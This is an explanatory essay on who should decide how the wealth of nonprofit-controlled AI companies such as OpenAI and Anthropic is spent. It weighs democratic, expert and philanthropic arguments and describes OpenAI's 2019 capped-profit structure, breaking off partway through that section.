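# Who should decide how the profits of a nonprofit-controlled AI company are used

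## What the question is and which companies it concerns

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and is still controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation appoints the board of the for-profit business, OpenAI Group, and owns part of it. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion, according to a tax filing that the New York Times obtained, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That makes it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the Foundation's mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) "benefits all of humanity". Eleven directors decide what that means in practice, and therefore what the money pays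 for. OpenAI describes ten of them as independent, and the eleventh is Sam Altman, the company's chief executive.

The public elects none of these people. Should it elect them, or make the spending decisions itself? Another possibility is a cooperative, a business owned by its members, who normally have one vote each regardless of how much they invested. Whoever takes over the decision would need some claim to speak for the people the money is meant to help, and the competence to spend it well.

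### A company whose parent nobody owns

An ordinary company belongs to its shareholders, who elect the directors, can sue them, and have a claim on whatever is left once the company has paid its bills. A nonprofit corporation has directors but no shareholders. It can earn money, pay good salaries and own a business, even a very large one, but it cannot distribute its surplus to the people who founded it or run it. A nonprofit parent is a nonprofit that controls a company, usually by holding its shares or appointing its board. The company may have investors who expect a return, but the parent has none.

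A nonprofit of this kind has a charitable purpose instead of owners. This purpose is an aim stated in its founding documents, and the law requires it to use its assets for that aim. OpenAI told the US tax authority in 2016 that it meant to advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole". According to *Nonprofit OpenAI's growth raises questions about charitable compliance*, an Associated Press story carried by TRT World, a nonprofit's primary activities must advance its charitable purpose, and nobody may use the nonprofit's work for private benefit.

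OpenAI's stated purpose binds it much more tightly than its stated plans. In the same application, OpenAI said that it did not intend to enter joint ventures with for-profit companies or develop commercial products, but it later did both. Andrew Steinberg, a lawyer on the American Bar Association's nonprofit committee, told the news agency that this was acceptable. An organisation must report changes to its plans on its annual tax returns, and OpenAI had done so.

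OpenAI's purpose is also so broad that it leaves nearly every decision about who gets what to the directors. A charity that exists to run a children's hospital has to spend its money on the hospital, but spending for "all of humanity" could plausibly include malaria drugs, research on AI safety, retraining for people who lose their jobs, or a cheque for every person on Earth (about $20 each, at the end-2025 valuation).

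Shareholders who think a board is wasting their money can vote the directors out or take them to court. A charity's beneficiaries can usually do neither, because they are an open-ended group (in OpenAI's case, everyone alive) that cannot hire a lawyer. In the United States, state attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose on the public's behalf. OpenAI deals with two of them because it is incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and it spent nearly a year in talks with both offices before it reorganised in October 2025. Voters elect both officials, which gives Californians and Delawareans a little influence that the rest of humanity lacks.

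An attorney general can step in when a charity spends outside its purpose or lets insiders enrich themselves. But the board chooses between proper uses, such as a vaccine programme and a fund for displaced workers, and an attorney general ordinarily has no grounds to overturn that choice merely because they dislike it.

### Profit, paper wealth and money to give away

Discussions of sharing AI "profits" involve three different quantities: profit, equity value and cash. Profit is what a company earns over some period minus its costs. Equity value is what its shares would sell for, which depends on the profits buyers expect years from now. A nonprofit parent needs cash to make grants, and it gets that cash by selling shares, receiving dividends, borrowing or taking donations.

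These can move in opposite directions. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported a net loss of more than $80 billion for the first half of 2026. Yet the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing to sell shares to the public, counts Anthropic as profitable for the purposes that matter most, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion over the same six months. About $72 billion of the loss came from convertible notes and similar instruments, which are essentially loans that turn into shares. As Anthropic's shares became more valuable, so did what it owed the lenders, and the accounts recorded the increase as a loss. A parent that owned a quarter of such a company would have become much richer while its subsidiary reported a huge loss.

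The OpenAI Foundation's accounts have a similar gap. The Foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of 2025. By the end of the year it held $140.2 billion of equity in the business and rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion. It awarded about $41 million in grants that year, or roughly one dollar for every $4,000 it held in December. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Foundation received its stake in its present form only at the end of October. Giving has since sped up. In December 2026 the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

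Even the larger sum is well under 1% of the assets. Federal tax law makes most private foundations pay out around 5% a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so that minimum does not apply to it. The Foundation has decent reasons to go slowly, because selling a stake this large takes time and can push down the price of the shares it still holds. It might one day spend the headline $167 billion, but that figure is a poor guide to how much the board or the public could allocate this year.

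### How much, who chooses, and who answers for it

Arguments about AI profits tend to conflate three questions: how much of the wealth goes to the public purpose, who decides what it pays for, and who can hold those decision-makers accountable. A good answer to one doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. For example, a founder could give away nearly everything to a foundation run by his own family, or a government could tax only a small share of the profits but let citizens vote on how to spend all of that revenue.

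The amount depends on timing as well as percentages. OpenAI promised in October 2025 to spend $25 billion on health and related causes but gave no time frame, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out. That would be $5 billion a year over five years, but only $500 million a year over fifty, an amount many existing foundations could match.

Deciding how the profits are used includes choosing causes, setting the pace of spending, hiring the staff who read applications, and approving grants. The public could have a binding say over any of these decisions while a board keeps the rest, or it could only advise. OpenAI convened an advisory board in 2025 that included the labour leader Dolores Huerta, and its guidance on the nonprofit's giving was nonbinding.

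Accountability means that somebody can demand reasons from whoever decides how the profits are used and penalize them if the reasons are bad, by removing directors, suing them or cutting off the money. Letting the public decide does not guarantee accountability. A group of citizens drawn by lot may represent the population far better than eleven directors do, but its members can't be voted out once they have spent the money and disbanded.

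Money is also only part of what a charity like OpenAI owes the public, since even a perfectly democratic grants programme would not fix a harmful product. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University who specialises in nonprofits, told the Associated Press that people tend to focus on the money, but that it matters just as much whether the product itself serves humanity as its makers envisioned.

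### Sharing the profits and deciding about them

Those who want AI's gains to reach everybody often say that they want to "democratise" AI. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, looked at how AI companies use the word and found four meanings:

- **Use:** making AI tools easy for a wide range of people to obtain and work with, as in Microsoft's plan to build "intelligence" into every application.
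- **Development:** letting more people help to design, build and test AI systems. Their example is BLOOM, a language model that more than 1,000 volunteers built over a year.
- **Profits:** spreading the value that accrues to the organisations that build and control advanced AI.
- **Governance:** spreading influence over the decisions themselves, including decisions about use, development and profits.

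Use, development and profits are matters of access, meaning who gets the tool, the code or the money, while governance is about who decides. Wide access can easily exist without collective decision-making, and vice versa. When Anthropic announced a fund for public purposes in October 2026, Elon Musk, who runs a rival company, recommended "giving the shares directly to the public". That would spread profits very widely without any collective decision. Conversely, a citizens' assembly (a group drawn by lot to mirror a population, which hears evidence and deliberates) might decide democratically to put an entire fund into one laboratory working on one disease, in which case the money would go to a few hundred scientists.

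Seger and colleagues give governance precedence because, they argue, spreading access is not good in itself and can do harm. Philanthropy, for instance, redistributes wealth inconsistently and may deepen inequality if donors manage it badly. Whether a given distribution is desirable depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, so those people should have influence over the decision. On this view, even a board that gives money away generously is not doing so democratically unless they have that influence.

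On this account, a democratic process is supposed to deliver legitimacy, meaning that people accept the process as fair and well considered even where they dislike the result. A process can meet that standard and still spend the money badly. The argument also requires some way of telling who is affected, and no electorate of the right size exists for a mission that covers all of humanity. Some processes have a stronger claim to legitimacy than others, on the same account. An open consultation includes only the people who choose to take part, so its conclusions carry little authority on behalf of everyone else. A representative group chosen by lot, with access to experts, has a better claim.

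### Anthropic: control without a claim on the money

OpenAI is the central case because one nonprofit both controls the company and owns a large stake in it. Any other AI developer with a nonprofit parent would face the same questions. Anthropic separates control from financial ownership. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects part of its board.

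The Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, it holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, rising over time to a majority. Anthropic's board picked the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors, as many charity boards do. In January 2026 the Trust appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court (Anthropic, 2026). Paul Christiano, one of the first five trustees, now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

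The Trust has no claim on Anthropic's profits because its Class T stock carries no economic rights, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, which cites the company's filing. Higher profits would not give it more to donate. It could influence the company's donations only through the directors it elects, and it cannot choose a majority of the board on its own. The Trust chooses three of the seven directors and shareholders elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, but needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The company can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' agreement if a large enough supermajority of stockholders votes for it.

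The money for public purposes comes from elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Each held between 241 and 246 million ordinary shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so 80% of their combined holdings would be about 1.36 billion shares. The company is adding 5% of its stock through a new Public Benefit Fund, and the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline not yet disclosed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* puts the total, including a scheme that matches employees' donations, at roughly 20% of the shares.

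The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* gives $1.5 trillion as the expected valuation for the company's stock market listing. At that valuation, 20% would be worth $300 billion, well above the OpenAI Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025, though OpenAI's valuation has risen since then. If the founders keep their word and the valuation holds, a company with no nonprofit parent may give more money than OpenAI, which has one.

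It is much less clear who will choose how the money is used. Donors who make pledges normally choose the recipients, so seven people would decide where a large part of this money goes. The Public Benefit Fund will be a wholly owned company. It may fund donations to nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations or help for workers displaced by AI. In October 2026, Anthropic said that it would give details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

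Outsiders have few ways to hold either to account. Anthropic concedes that the public benefit form makes directors directly accountable only to stockholders, and experts quoted in La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* say the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The attorneys general who oversee the OpenAI Foundation's assets have no comparable charity to supervise in Anthropic's case, at least until the founders' shares or the fund's money reach one.

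## The arguments for and against letting the public decide

When John D. Rockefeller asked Congress to charter his foundation, he offered to let a board appointed by Congress veto members of the foundation's own board, according to RealClearPolicy's *Is Philanthropy Anti-Democratic?* (2018). Congress still refused. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who later joined the Supreme Court, told a Senate committee in 1916 that the foundation was "inconsistent with our democratic aspirations". Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford who recounts the episode in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, adds that for most of the nineteenth century nobody in the United States could create a grantmaking foundation without a democratic body's approval. Today anyone can create one without that approval, and the OpenAI Foundation's directors didn't need a legislature's consent to take charge of $167 billion.

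### Private power over public matters

Reich's case against foundations starts from political equality. A democracy owes its citizens an equal chance to influence public life, which takes more than free elections. A large foundation turns private money into influence over schools, health or science. People who dislike the result can't vote the foundation out or take their business elsewhere, and the organisations that know its work best want its next grant, so they have little reason to criticise it. Taxpayers also bear some of the cost, since subsidies for charitable gifts cost the United States more than $50 billion in federal revenue in 2016. Reich concludes that foundations owe the public a justification that ordinary private spending does not require.

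Lechterman (2022), in *The Tyranny of Generosity and How we Can Tame it*, starts from a similar premise but reaches a narrower conclusion. He argues that democracy requires citizens to decide public matters together as equals, while philanthropy lets people decide them privately, according to their wealth. Some public goods, such as poverty relief, basic education and police protection, sustain people's standing as free and equal citizens. Lechterman thinks citizens must control these almost exclusively through public bodies. He accepts donors funding art, religion or sport, where people disagree deeply about what is worth having and a majority would pay only for its own tastes.

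In *Critical Dialogue*, a 2023 exchange with Lechterman in which they review each other's books, Emma Saunders-Hastings is more concerned with the relationships that giving creates. She argues that donors can damage democratic equality by taking control of matters that concern everyone, or by treating recipients paternalistically, putting their own judgement in place of the recipients'.

The complaints about rich people buying influence and about tax deductions apply less to OpenAI than to the Gates Foundation. OpenAI's directors don't owe their seats to personal fortunes, and most of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth comes from the rising value of a business rather than from gifts that donors deducted from their taxes. The complaint about accountability applies to OpenAI at least as much. OpenAI has also promised $25 billion for health and related causes, which partly overlap with the services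 that Lechterman wants public bodies to control. He would not close all of health care to private donors, but judges each service by how closely it relates to people's basic rights. By that test, basic vaccination needs public control much more than speculative research does.

Defenders of foundations deny that foundations need special justification. Reich collects their replies in Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*. The economist Christopher Coyne thinks that setting up a foundation is a form of consumption, like buying a fancy car. Reich answers that Coyne should then want to abolish tax incentives for foundations and charge sales tax on new ones. Larry Kramer, who had just become president of the Hewlett Foundation, said that public scrutiny kept him accountable. Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* supports the same view with the example of federal judges,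 who are formally independent, though the Supreme Court's decisions have tended to follow election results.

Lechterman suggests that Americans may have already consented to leaving health and education to philanthropists, since they could vote for a larger state role and mostly don't. Saunders-Hastings replies that communities funded by philanthropists often object, and that a national election is a poor way to find out what they accept, because someone can vote for low taxes without approving of what a particular foundation does to the local school.

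### A say for everyone affected

One argument for letting the public decide is that people should have a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, describes this as a basic intuition about what democracy is for, because people without a say are subject to forces they can barely control. The introduction to *The All-Affected Principle* (2024), a book on democratic inclusion, opens with a Neal Stephenson novel in which a billionaire sets out to fix the climate by firing projectiles from a base in Texas. Even readers who think he might be right about the climate tend to feel that he should have asked other people first. If AI companies' profits become large enough to change how millions of people live, then by this reasoning those people should share in deciding how to use them.

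People are often affected by decisions, and this usually does not entitle them to a vote. A new restaurant may ruin the one next door, but the neighbour has no right to veto it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* argues more generally that arguments for global democracy do not explain clearly enough what is wrong with being affected. The objection seems especially strong for gifts. If a foundation funds a clinic in Kenya, a villager in Laos who might have received the money has not lost anything that belonged to her.

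OpenAI has weakened that reply by choosing a purpose that covers all of humanity. The villager in Laos is therefore among the people for whom the directors hold the money, which gives her a better claim than the restaurant owner has. But hers is a claim to benefit from the money, and a claim to decide how it is used needs a further argument. A child whose grandparents leave money in trust is entitled to have the trustees spend it for her good, but nobody thinks this entitles her to run the trust. Adults can reasonably resent that comparison. The case for public choice depends on treating the beneficiaries as people who can judge their own interests, as democracies normally do.

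### If the beneficiary is humanity, who votes?

*Who Should Decide?* (2024) defines what political theorists call the boundary problem as the question of who should have a say in a decision for it to count as democratic. A vote cannot settle this question, because somebody must first decide who takes part in it. The political theorist F. G. Whelan concluded that democratic theory cannot resolve disputes about boundaries. Tännsjö quotes this passage in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* as the most radical criticism of giving votes to the people a decision affects.

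Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody can identify the people a decision affects before knowing what the decision is. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation must choose between a malaria programme in Nigeria and retraining for American office workers. The decision mainly affects Nigerian families if the foundation chooses the malaria programme, and American workers and their employers if it chooses retraining. We would need to know the outcome to draw up the list of voters, but the outcome depends on who is on the list. Letting both groups vote doesn't fix this, because somebody chose those two options and left out others, such as flood defences in Bangladesh, that would have affected other people.

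Goodin (2011), in *Democratically Binding*, avoids this problem by restating the principle to cover everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. This would give nearly everybody alive a vote on everything. He thinks including people with no stake in a question does little harm, because they will vote more or less at random and their votes will cancel out.

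The conclusion is hard to avoid for the OpenAI Foundation, since its money could go to anyone. Goodin himself doubts that the world can achieve a global democracy. Sovereign states guard their own electorates, voters speak thousands of languages, and people's sympathy for strangers is so limited that he thinks it may even be wrong to aim for one in the world as it is. A global assembly chosen by lot would be smaller and more practical, but it would raise the same political difficulty. In an assembly of 1,000 people that mirrored the world's population, about 180 members would come from India and about 40 from the United States, and Americans might not accept such an assembly deciding how to use an American company's wealth.

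The rival principles do no better. One gives a vote to everyone who is subject to a decision, as citizens are subject to their country's laws. But a grant doesn't require anyone to do anything, so under this principle the public may have no claim to vote on grants. Another takes existing communities as given and lets each decide its own affairs. Goodin rejects this because, by that principle, a community in which one person in a thousand could vote would be as democratic as one in which every adult could, and campaigners for women's votes would have been wrong to appeal to democracy. *Who Should Decide?* concludes that neither the affected principle nor the subjected principle fits every case.

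*Defining the demos* proposes focusing less on who votes and more on what they may do. On this view, democracy means people acting together, and any group may run its own affairs, just as one person may, within limits on harming outsiders. This works well for a town spending its own taxes, but less well for money that a charity holds for everybody, because no smaller group can claim that money as its own. A national assembly or a panel of a few hundred people could still decide how to use it, but it would be deciding on behalf of others, who would need some protection that a town council doesn't have to provide.

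A cooperative also faces the boundary problem. If OpenAI's users owned it and had one vote each, they would be equal to one another, but people without internet access would have no vote. Saunders-Hastings makes this objection to giving circles, in which middle-class donors pool their money and choose causes together. She calls them "highly deliberative aristocratic" bodies. Lechterman extends the point to firms, arguing that a company governed democratically by its workers may still have the same power over everyone else.

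### Foreigners and future people

Critics of public choice object on practical grounds that it will tend to give too little to people who live far away or have not yet been born. These people may be the ones who could gain most from a given sum, but they have no vote in a national process, and voters care most about people near them.

This is a serious objection to letting American voters or Californian taxpayers decide, but a weaker one to a global assembly, which would at least include people from other countries. It is weaker still as a defence of the existing board, because the eleven directors also come from particular places and have limited sympathies. The board's advantage is its charitable purpose, which lets an attorney general object if the directors ignore the rest of the world entirely.

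Future people are a harder case because, as Goodin notes, they cannot vote. He looks instead to guardians, who act for children or for adults who cannot manage their own affairs. A good guardian must know the other person's interests and be willing to act on them when they conflict with the guardian's own. We normally look for both qualities in someone close to the person. Parents vote partly with their children in mind, so Goodin thinks the near future is reasonably safe. But nobody is close to people who will live three hundred years from now. Either a board of trustees or assembly members holding seats reserved for the purpose could claim to be their guardian, and it isn't obvious which would do the job better.

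### What contributors are owed

Another argument for letting the public decide is that the public helped create AI's value. Seger and colleagues note that generative AI unlocks economic value in training data that people produced over centuries. In its manifesto *How to Make AI Serve the Public*, the advocacy group One Project goes much further, claiming that the returns are "rightfully ours" because the public created most of the value that makes AI possible. One Project wants a public dividend from AI, with the public deciding through participatory budgeting, in which residents choose how to spend part of a budget.

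Unlike the arguments from charitable purpose, the argument from contribution applies to every AI company, including those that never promised to benefit humanity. It is weakest where it moves from contribution to control, because even if people deserve payment for their work, a company can pay them without giving them a vote. Seger and colleagues mention licensed datasets, whose contributors are paid for letting companies train on their work. Voting would also exclude many of the most important contributors, who are dead, and equal votes would not reflect how much contributions vary. A programmer with a lot of code in the training data, for example, contributed more than someone who has never written anything online.

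A defender could answer that the value can't be traced to individuals because it comes from the pool as a whole. Public ownership of the pool would then seem fairer than paying millions of people tiny amounts, and One Project compares the pool to the public airwaves. I think this argument supports the public's claim to a share better than its claim to decide. It also supports a state-held stake in AI companies at least as well as a vote on one nonprofit's grants, and it largely leaves out the researchers, investors and chipmakers who turned the pool into a product.

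### Many minds or expert minds

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, is the best-known defender of the view that a large, diverse group of people can make better decisions than a few similar people. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) call for a global assembly of randomly selected people. They argue that random selection brings in an unusually wide range of voices and experience, so the assembly's recommendations better match what the wider population wants.

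Variety can also improve accuracy. Suppose a health programme would save 10 lives for every million dollars. Three directors with similar backgrounds estimate 14, 15 and 16, and three citizens picked by lot estimate 4, 9 and 20. The directors' individual estimates are slightly closer, missing by 5 on average compared with 5.7 for the citizens. But the average of the citizens' estimates is 11, which misses by only 1 because their errors largely cancel. The directors' average is 15, which still misses by 5 because they all guessed too high.

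The arithmetic behind this is general:

squared error of the group's average = average squared error of its members − variance of their guesses

The citizens' collective error is 45.7 − 44.7 = 1, and the directors' is 25.7 − 0.7 = 25. A group can therefore be accurate because its members know a lot or because their estimates differ.

These numbers were chosen to make the point. If all the citizens had watched the same misleading documentary, they would have erred in the same direction too. Some questions also have no correct answer for a group to converge on, such as whether to save an infant's life or give several teenagers ten years of schooling. For those questions, the case for random selection has to be that it tracks what people want.

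The argument for letting specialists decide is also strong. Programmes differ greatly in how much good they do per dollar, and voters have little of the training or time needed to tell them apart. A board with expert staff may therefore do far more good than the public would. For example, if the best programme saved a life for $5,000 and an appealing alternative did so for $50,000 (both figures are invented), moving $1 billion to the better one would save another 180,000 lives.

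However, the argument compares ideal specialists with ordinary voters, and real foundations look less impressive. Edwin Embree, a foundation leader, complained in his 1949 article "Timid Billions" that foundations weren't doing the pioneering work they existed for. Gara LaMarche, who spent more than 15 years at two of the world's largest foundations, called them risk-averse. In Boston Review's *Democratize Pluralism and Discovery*, Saunders-Hastings says the public should be deeply suspicious of the idea that the rich are uniquely suited to look after everyone else. She is criticizing wealthy donors, though, so malaria epidemiologists could fairly say the criticism doesn't apply to them.

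The better reply is that the public can hire epidemiologists too. One Project wants citizens to set goals and experts to carry them out. A citizens' assembly could decide how much to spend on saving lives and how much on education, then leave specialists to find the best programmes in each. That would keep most of the gains from expertise unless the public chose a cause that does very little good, in which case experts could only help pursue it more efficiently.

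### Risks a majority would not take

Reich criticises foundations for their lack of accountability, but he also defends them on that ground, in what he calls the discovery argument. A democratic government doesn't know the best means to its own aims, so somebody has to experiment, and experiments often fail. Politicians who fund failures may lose their seats, and companies need results quickly. Foundations face neither pressure and can wait decades, so they can try things that governments and markets would not, and the public can take over whatever works.

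Reich sees a foundation project as a trial that the public can later choose to fund. His best example is Andrew Carnegie's libraries. Carnegie paid for the buildings on condition that towns contributed public money, usually 10% a year. Between 1911 and 1917 his philanthropy helped create more than 1,500 public libraries. The programme ended soon afterwards, but citizens liked the libraries enough to make their towns pay for them in full.

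Saunders-Hastings accepts that discovery matters but denies that rich people have to direct it. Governments could reduce the tax breaks for foundations and use the money for a contest open to anyone, with grants of $10 million or $50 million awarded by jury or lottery. Reich replies that America's National Science Foundation already does much the same, and that politicians interfere with such bodies. Shortly before he wrote, the Senate passed a bill to defund nearly all of that foundation's political science research. Private foundations also cost the public less, since most of the money isn't the public's.

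But Reich says he doesn't know whether foundations actually take the risks that justify them. He also thinks that concern for reputation makes them cautious. This complicates Kramer's claim that public opinion keeps foundations accountable, because the more a foundation fears bad publicity, the less it will risk an embarrassing failure. The OpenAI Foundation may have more reason than most to be cautious, because it controls a company that has many critics and a product to sell.

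A foundation's size also affects this argument. Two of Reich's critics wanted to cap foundations at $5 billion or $15 billion. Reich saw no pressing need, because the Gates Foundation's $3 billion a year was tiny beside the more than $600 billion of public money that Americans spent on schools. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's holdings were eleven times the higher cap. Spending 5% of them a year would mean about $8 billion, which is still small next to a large government's budget. If AI profits grow as investors hope, the Foundation's spending may not stay small by comparison, and then there would be no larger public body to judge its projects and decide whether to adopt them.

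Majorities can also neglect causes for reasons unrelated to risk. Boston Review's *The Power and Influence of Grantors* says foundations are free to serve needs that majorities overlook. But the public can decide without majority rule. Lechterman proposes giving every citizen a voucher to pass on to an organisation of their choice, with extra vouchers available at a rising price. A religious minority could then fund its own projects without winning a vote. Vouchers for OpenAI's wealth, at about $20 a person, would spread power very widely, but without the deliberation that citizens' assemblies are designed for. They would also be a poor way to pay for anything as expensive as a vaccine trial.

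### A fixed purpose and an existing legislature

One could object that the directors must make this decision, whatever the public prefers. If a majority of the public could redirect a charity's money, they could vote to spend all of it on themselves, and the charitable purpose would protect nobody.

If Americans voted to turn the OpenAI Foundation's wealth into a tax rebate for Americans, an attorney general should stop it. But the directors could let a public body make some of the many choices that the foundation's broad purpose leaves open, while keeping the power to refuse any choice outside that purpose. The same legal limits would apply whether the directors or the public body decided.

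Some critics question whether a founding purpose should bind later generations at all. Reich agrees with John Stuart Mill, who in 1833 thought it barely sane to make any human arrangement permanent, and would limit how long foundations can last. Rockefeller's advisers proposed a limit of 100 years. But Lechterman thinks that respecting founders' wishes, within limits, makes people today engage with the wisdom of earlier generations. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so its founders' wishes do not yet bind a later generation.

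Taxation is a simpler alternative. Elected governments can already tax AI profits and spend the proceeds, and voters can remove them if they spend badly, so a second electorate for a private fund may be unnecessary. Letting a company organise its own democracy is also risky. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes*, which discusses OpenAI's grants for public deliberation about AI rules, asks whether we would trust an oil company to fund a process for regulating oil. Even a sponsor that never interferes may choose the questions, and OpenAI's suggested list left out several topics on which critics had attacked it, such as copyright in training data.

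I find this persuasive for the profits of AI companies in general, but less so for money that a charity already holds. Taxing OpenAI's future profits would not determine what the Foundation does with its shares. National legislatures also answer only to their own voters. Seger and colleagues observe that existing democratic institutions can get bogged down in politics and have no say over decisions made outside democratic societies. Saunders-Hastings writes that wealthy interests have often captured democratic institutions. Lechterman prefers taxes and public administration for essential goods, but accepts that philanthropists who stand in for governments take on some of a government's democratic duties. They should give the people they affect real opportunities for input and oversight, and treat the arrangement as temporary.

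### Fair procedure and good results

Many of these disagreements are about what makes a decision legitimate. Some people judge this by whether those with a claim to take part could do so on fair terms and with decent information. Others judge it by what the decision achieved. These standards can conflict, since a board that consulted nobody might eradicate malaria and a scrupulously fair world assembly might waste the money.

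Lechterman's objection to philanthropy is mainly procedural. Private control of basic goods troubles him even when the donor performs well, so good results would not answer his objection. The case for specialists and Reich's discovery argument are both about results. Landemore, unusually, defends a democratic procedure partly by its results, so part of her case would fail if randomly chosen citizens regularly picked worse programmes than boards did.

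Neither a fair procedure nor good results are enough alone to make a decision legitimate. Goodin points out that a majority vote leaves open who set the agenda and who could vote, and that even a perfectly conducted majority may not do some things, such as take people's property without due process. To judge results, someone has to decide whether a year of healthy life in Malawi counts the same as one in California, which raises the question of procedure again. Public acceptance doesn't settle legitimacy either. People may accept a board because it is generous or because they have never heard of it, and neither is a good reason to think it has a right to decide.

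### Four questions for every case

The institutions that already give away or share out large sums differ so much that a single score for how democratic they are would be useless. Asking the same four questions about each is more informative.

1. Who is included? The answer should count the people outside as well as those inside, and should cover how the insiders got there: by election, by lot, by membership, by appointment or by turning up.
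2. What do they decide, and does it bind? Choosing between two grants on somebody else's shortlist is a much smaller power than setting the budget. Advice that a board can ignore is smaller again.
3. What protects those left out? A legal purpose, a court, a guardian or a reserved seat might do it. For money meant for all of humanity, nearly everyone is left out of any process small enough to run.
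4. What were the results? This means what the money did for people compared with what a plausible alternative would have done, including an ordinary board with good staff. High turnout and satisfied participants are worth having, but they belong under procedure.

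## OpenAI's capped-profit promise, 2015 to 2025

OpenAI's founding statement of December 2015 contained no plan for sharing profits, because the founders meant to run the laboratory on donations. OpenAI (2015) aimed to "build value for everyone rather than shareholders". Everyone would gain from the research itself, because OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code and would share any patents with the world. Donors including Musk, Altman and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman had committed $1 billion, and OpenAI expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years.

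The statement also called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) reprinted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day it came out. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) has the same words. The copy now on OpenAI's website says only "as possible", without the safety condition. Neither version gives anyone outside OpenAI a part in judging what is safe to share.

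### Altman's talk of an elected board

Altman, then OpenAI's co-chair, went further in 2016, when he told the New Yorker that OpenAI was planning a way for "wide swaths of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board". He said that if he weren't involved, he would be asking "Why do these fuckers get to decide what happens to me?" According to The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn’t Want To Be Your AI King*, he had been reading James Madison's notes on the US Constitutional Convention for guidance on managing the transition.

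The published remark leaves out who would vote, what the board would control and whether OpenAI would have to obey it. It also leaves out money, which is unsurprising because OpenAI was then a nonprofit with nothing to sell. But a board with real authority over OpenAI would eventually have had authority over its profits too.

In 2023, Altman told ABC News that representatives of major governments and trusted international institutions could write a document governing what AI systems may do. That June, an interviewer at a Bloomberg conference asked why the public should trust him. He answered that the public shouldn't, that the board could fire him, and that the governance of the technology "belongs to humanity as a whole", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Sam Altman*. Analytics India Magazine also quotes him as saying in that interview that the board itself, over time, "needs to be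 democratised to include all of humanity".

That last remark bears directly on the profits, since by 2023 the board controlled the nonprofit that stood to receive them. In *Sam Altman Is the Oppenheimer of Our Age*, a magazine profile from the same year, Altman describes a man who came to a talk worried that OpenAI would choose the values in its AI. The man left more worried, because Altman had persuaded him that the world would choose them.

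OpenAI never held an election. In *Sam Altman, then and now* (2024), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus set the New Yorker quotation beside OpenAI's announcement of a new safety committee, which included Altman, and asked, "What happened to the wide swaths of the world?" Nobody could have sued over the plan, because a plan that a chief executive mentions to a journalist is not legally binding. The promise about profits was firmer, because OpenAI wrote it into contracts.

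### How the 2019 cap worked

By 2019 OpenAI had decided that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, far more than its donors had given. In March of that year it set up a for-profit business, OpenAI LP, the forerunner of today's OpenAI Group. OpenAI LP was a limited partnership in which the nonprofit, as general partner, made the decisions, while investors and employees, as limited partners, shared in the returns.

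OpenAI (2019) called the result a "capped-profit" company. The money was to flow as follows:

1. Each investor or employee agreed a cap in advance, which was the most that they could ever receive. For the first round of investors it was 100 times what they had put in.
2. When the business had profits to distribute, it paid the limited partners up to their caps.
3. Once a partner had received the full amount of the cap, that partner's claim was finished.
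4. Everything left over belonged to the nonprofit. This leftover is the residual.

Take a first-round investor who put in $10 million. TechCrunch used this example in 2019 to show how high the cap was, since the investor could receive $1 billion before the nonprofit got anything from that investment. If we treat the $10 million as the only claim on the business, the split looks like this:

| Total paid out over the years | To the investor | To the nonprofit | Nonprofit's share |
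|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 | 0% |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 | 0% |
| $2 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 50% |
| $10 billion | $1 billion | $9 billion | 90% |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $99 billion | 99% |

With many investors, the same sum applies to the total of their caps:

nonprofit's receipts = total payouts − total of all caps (or zero, if the caps are larger)

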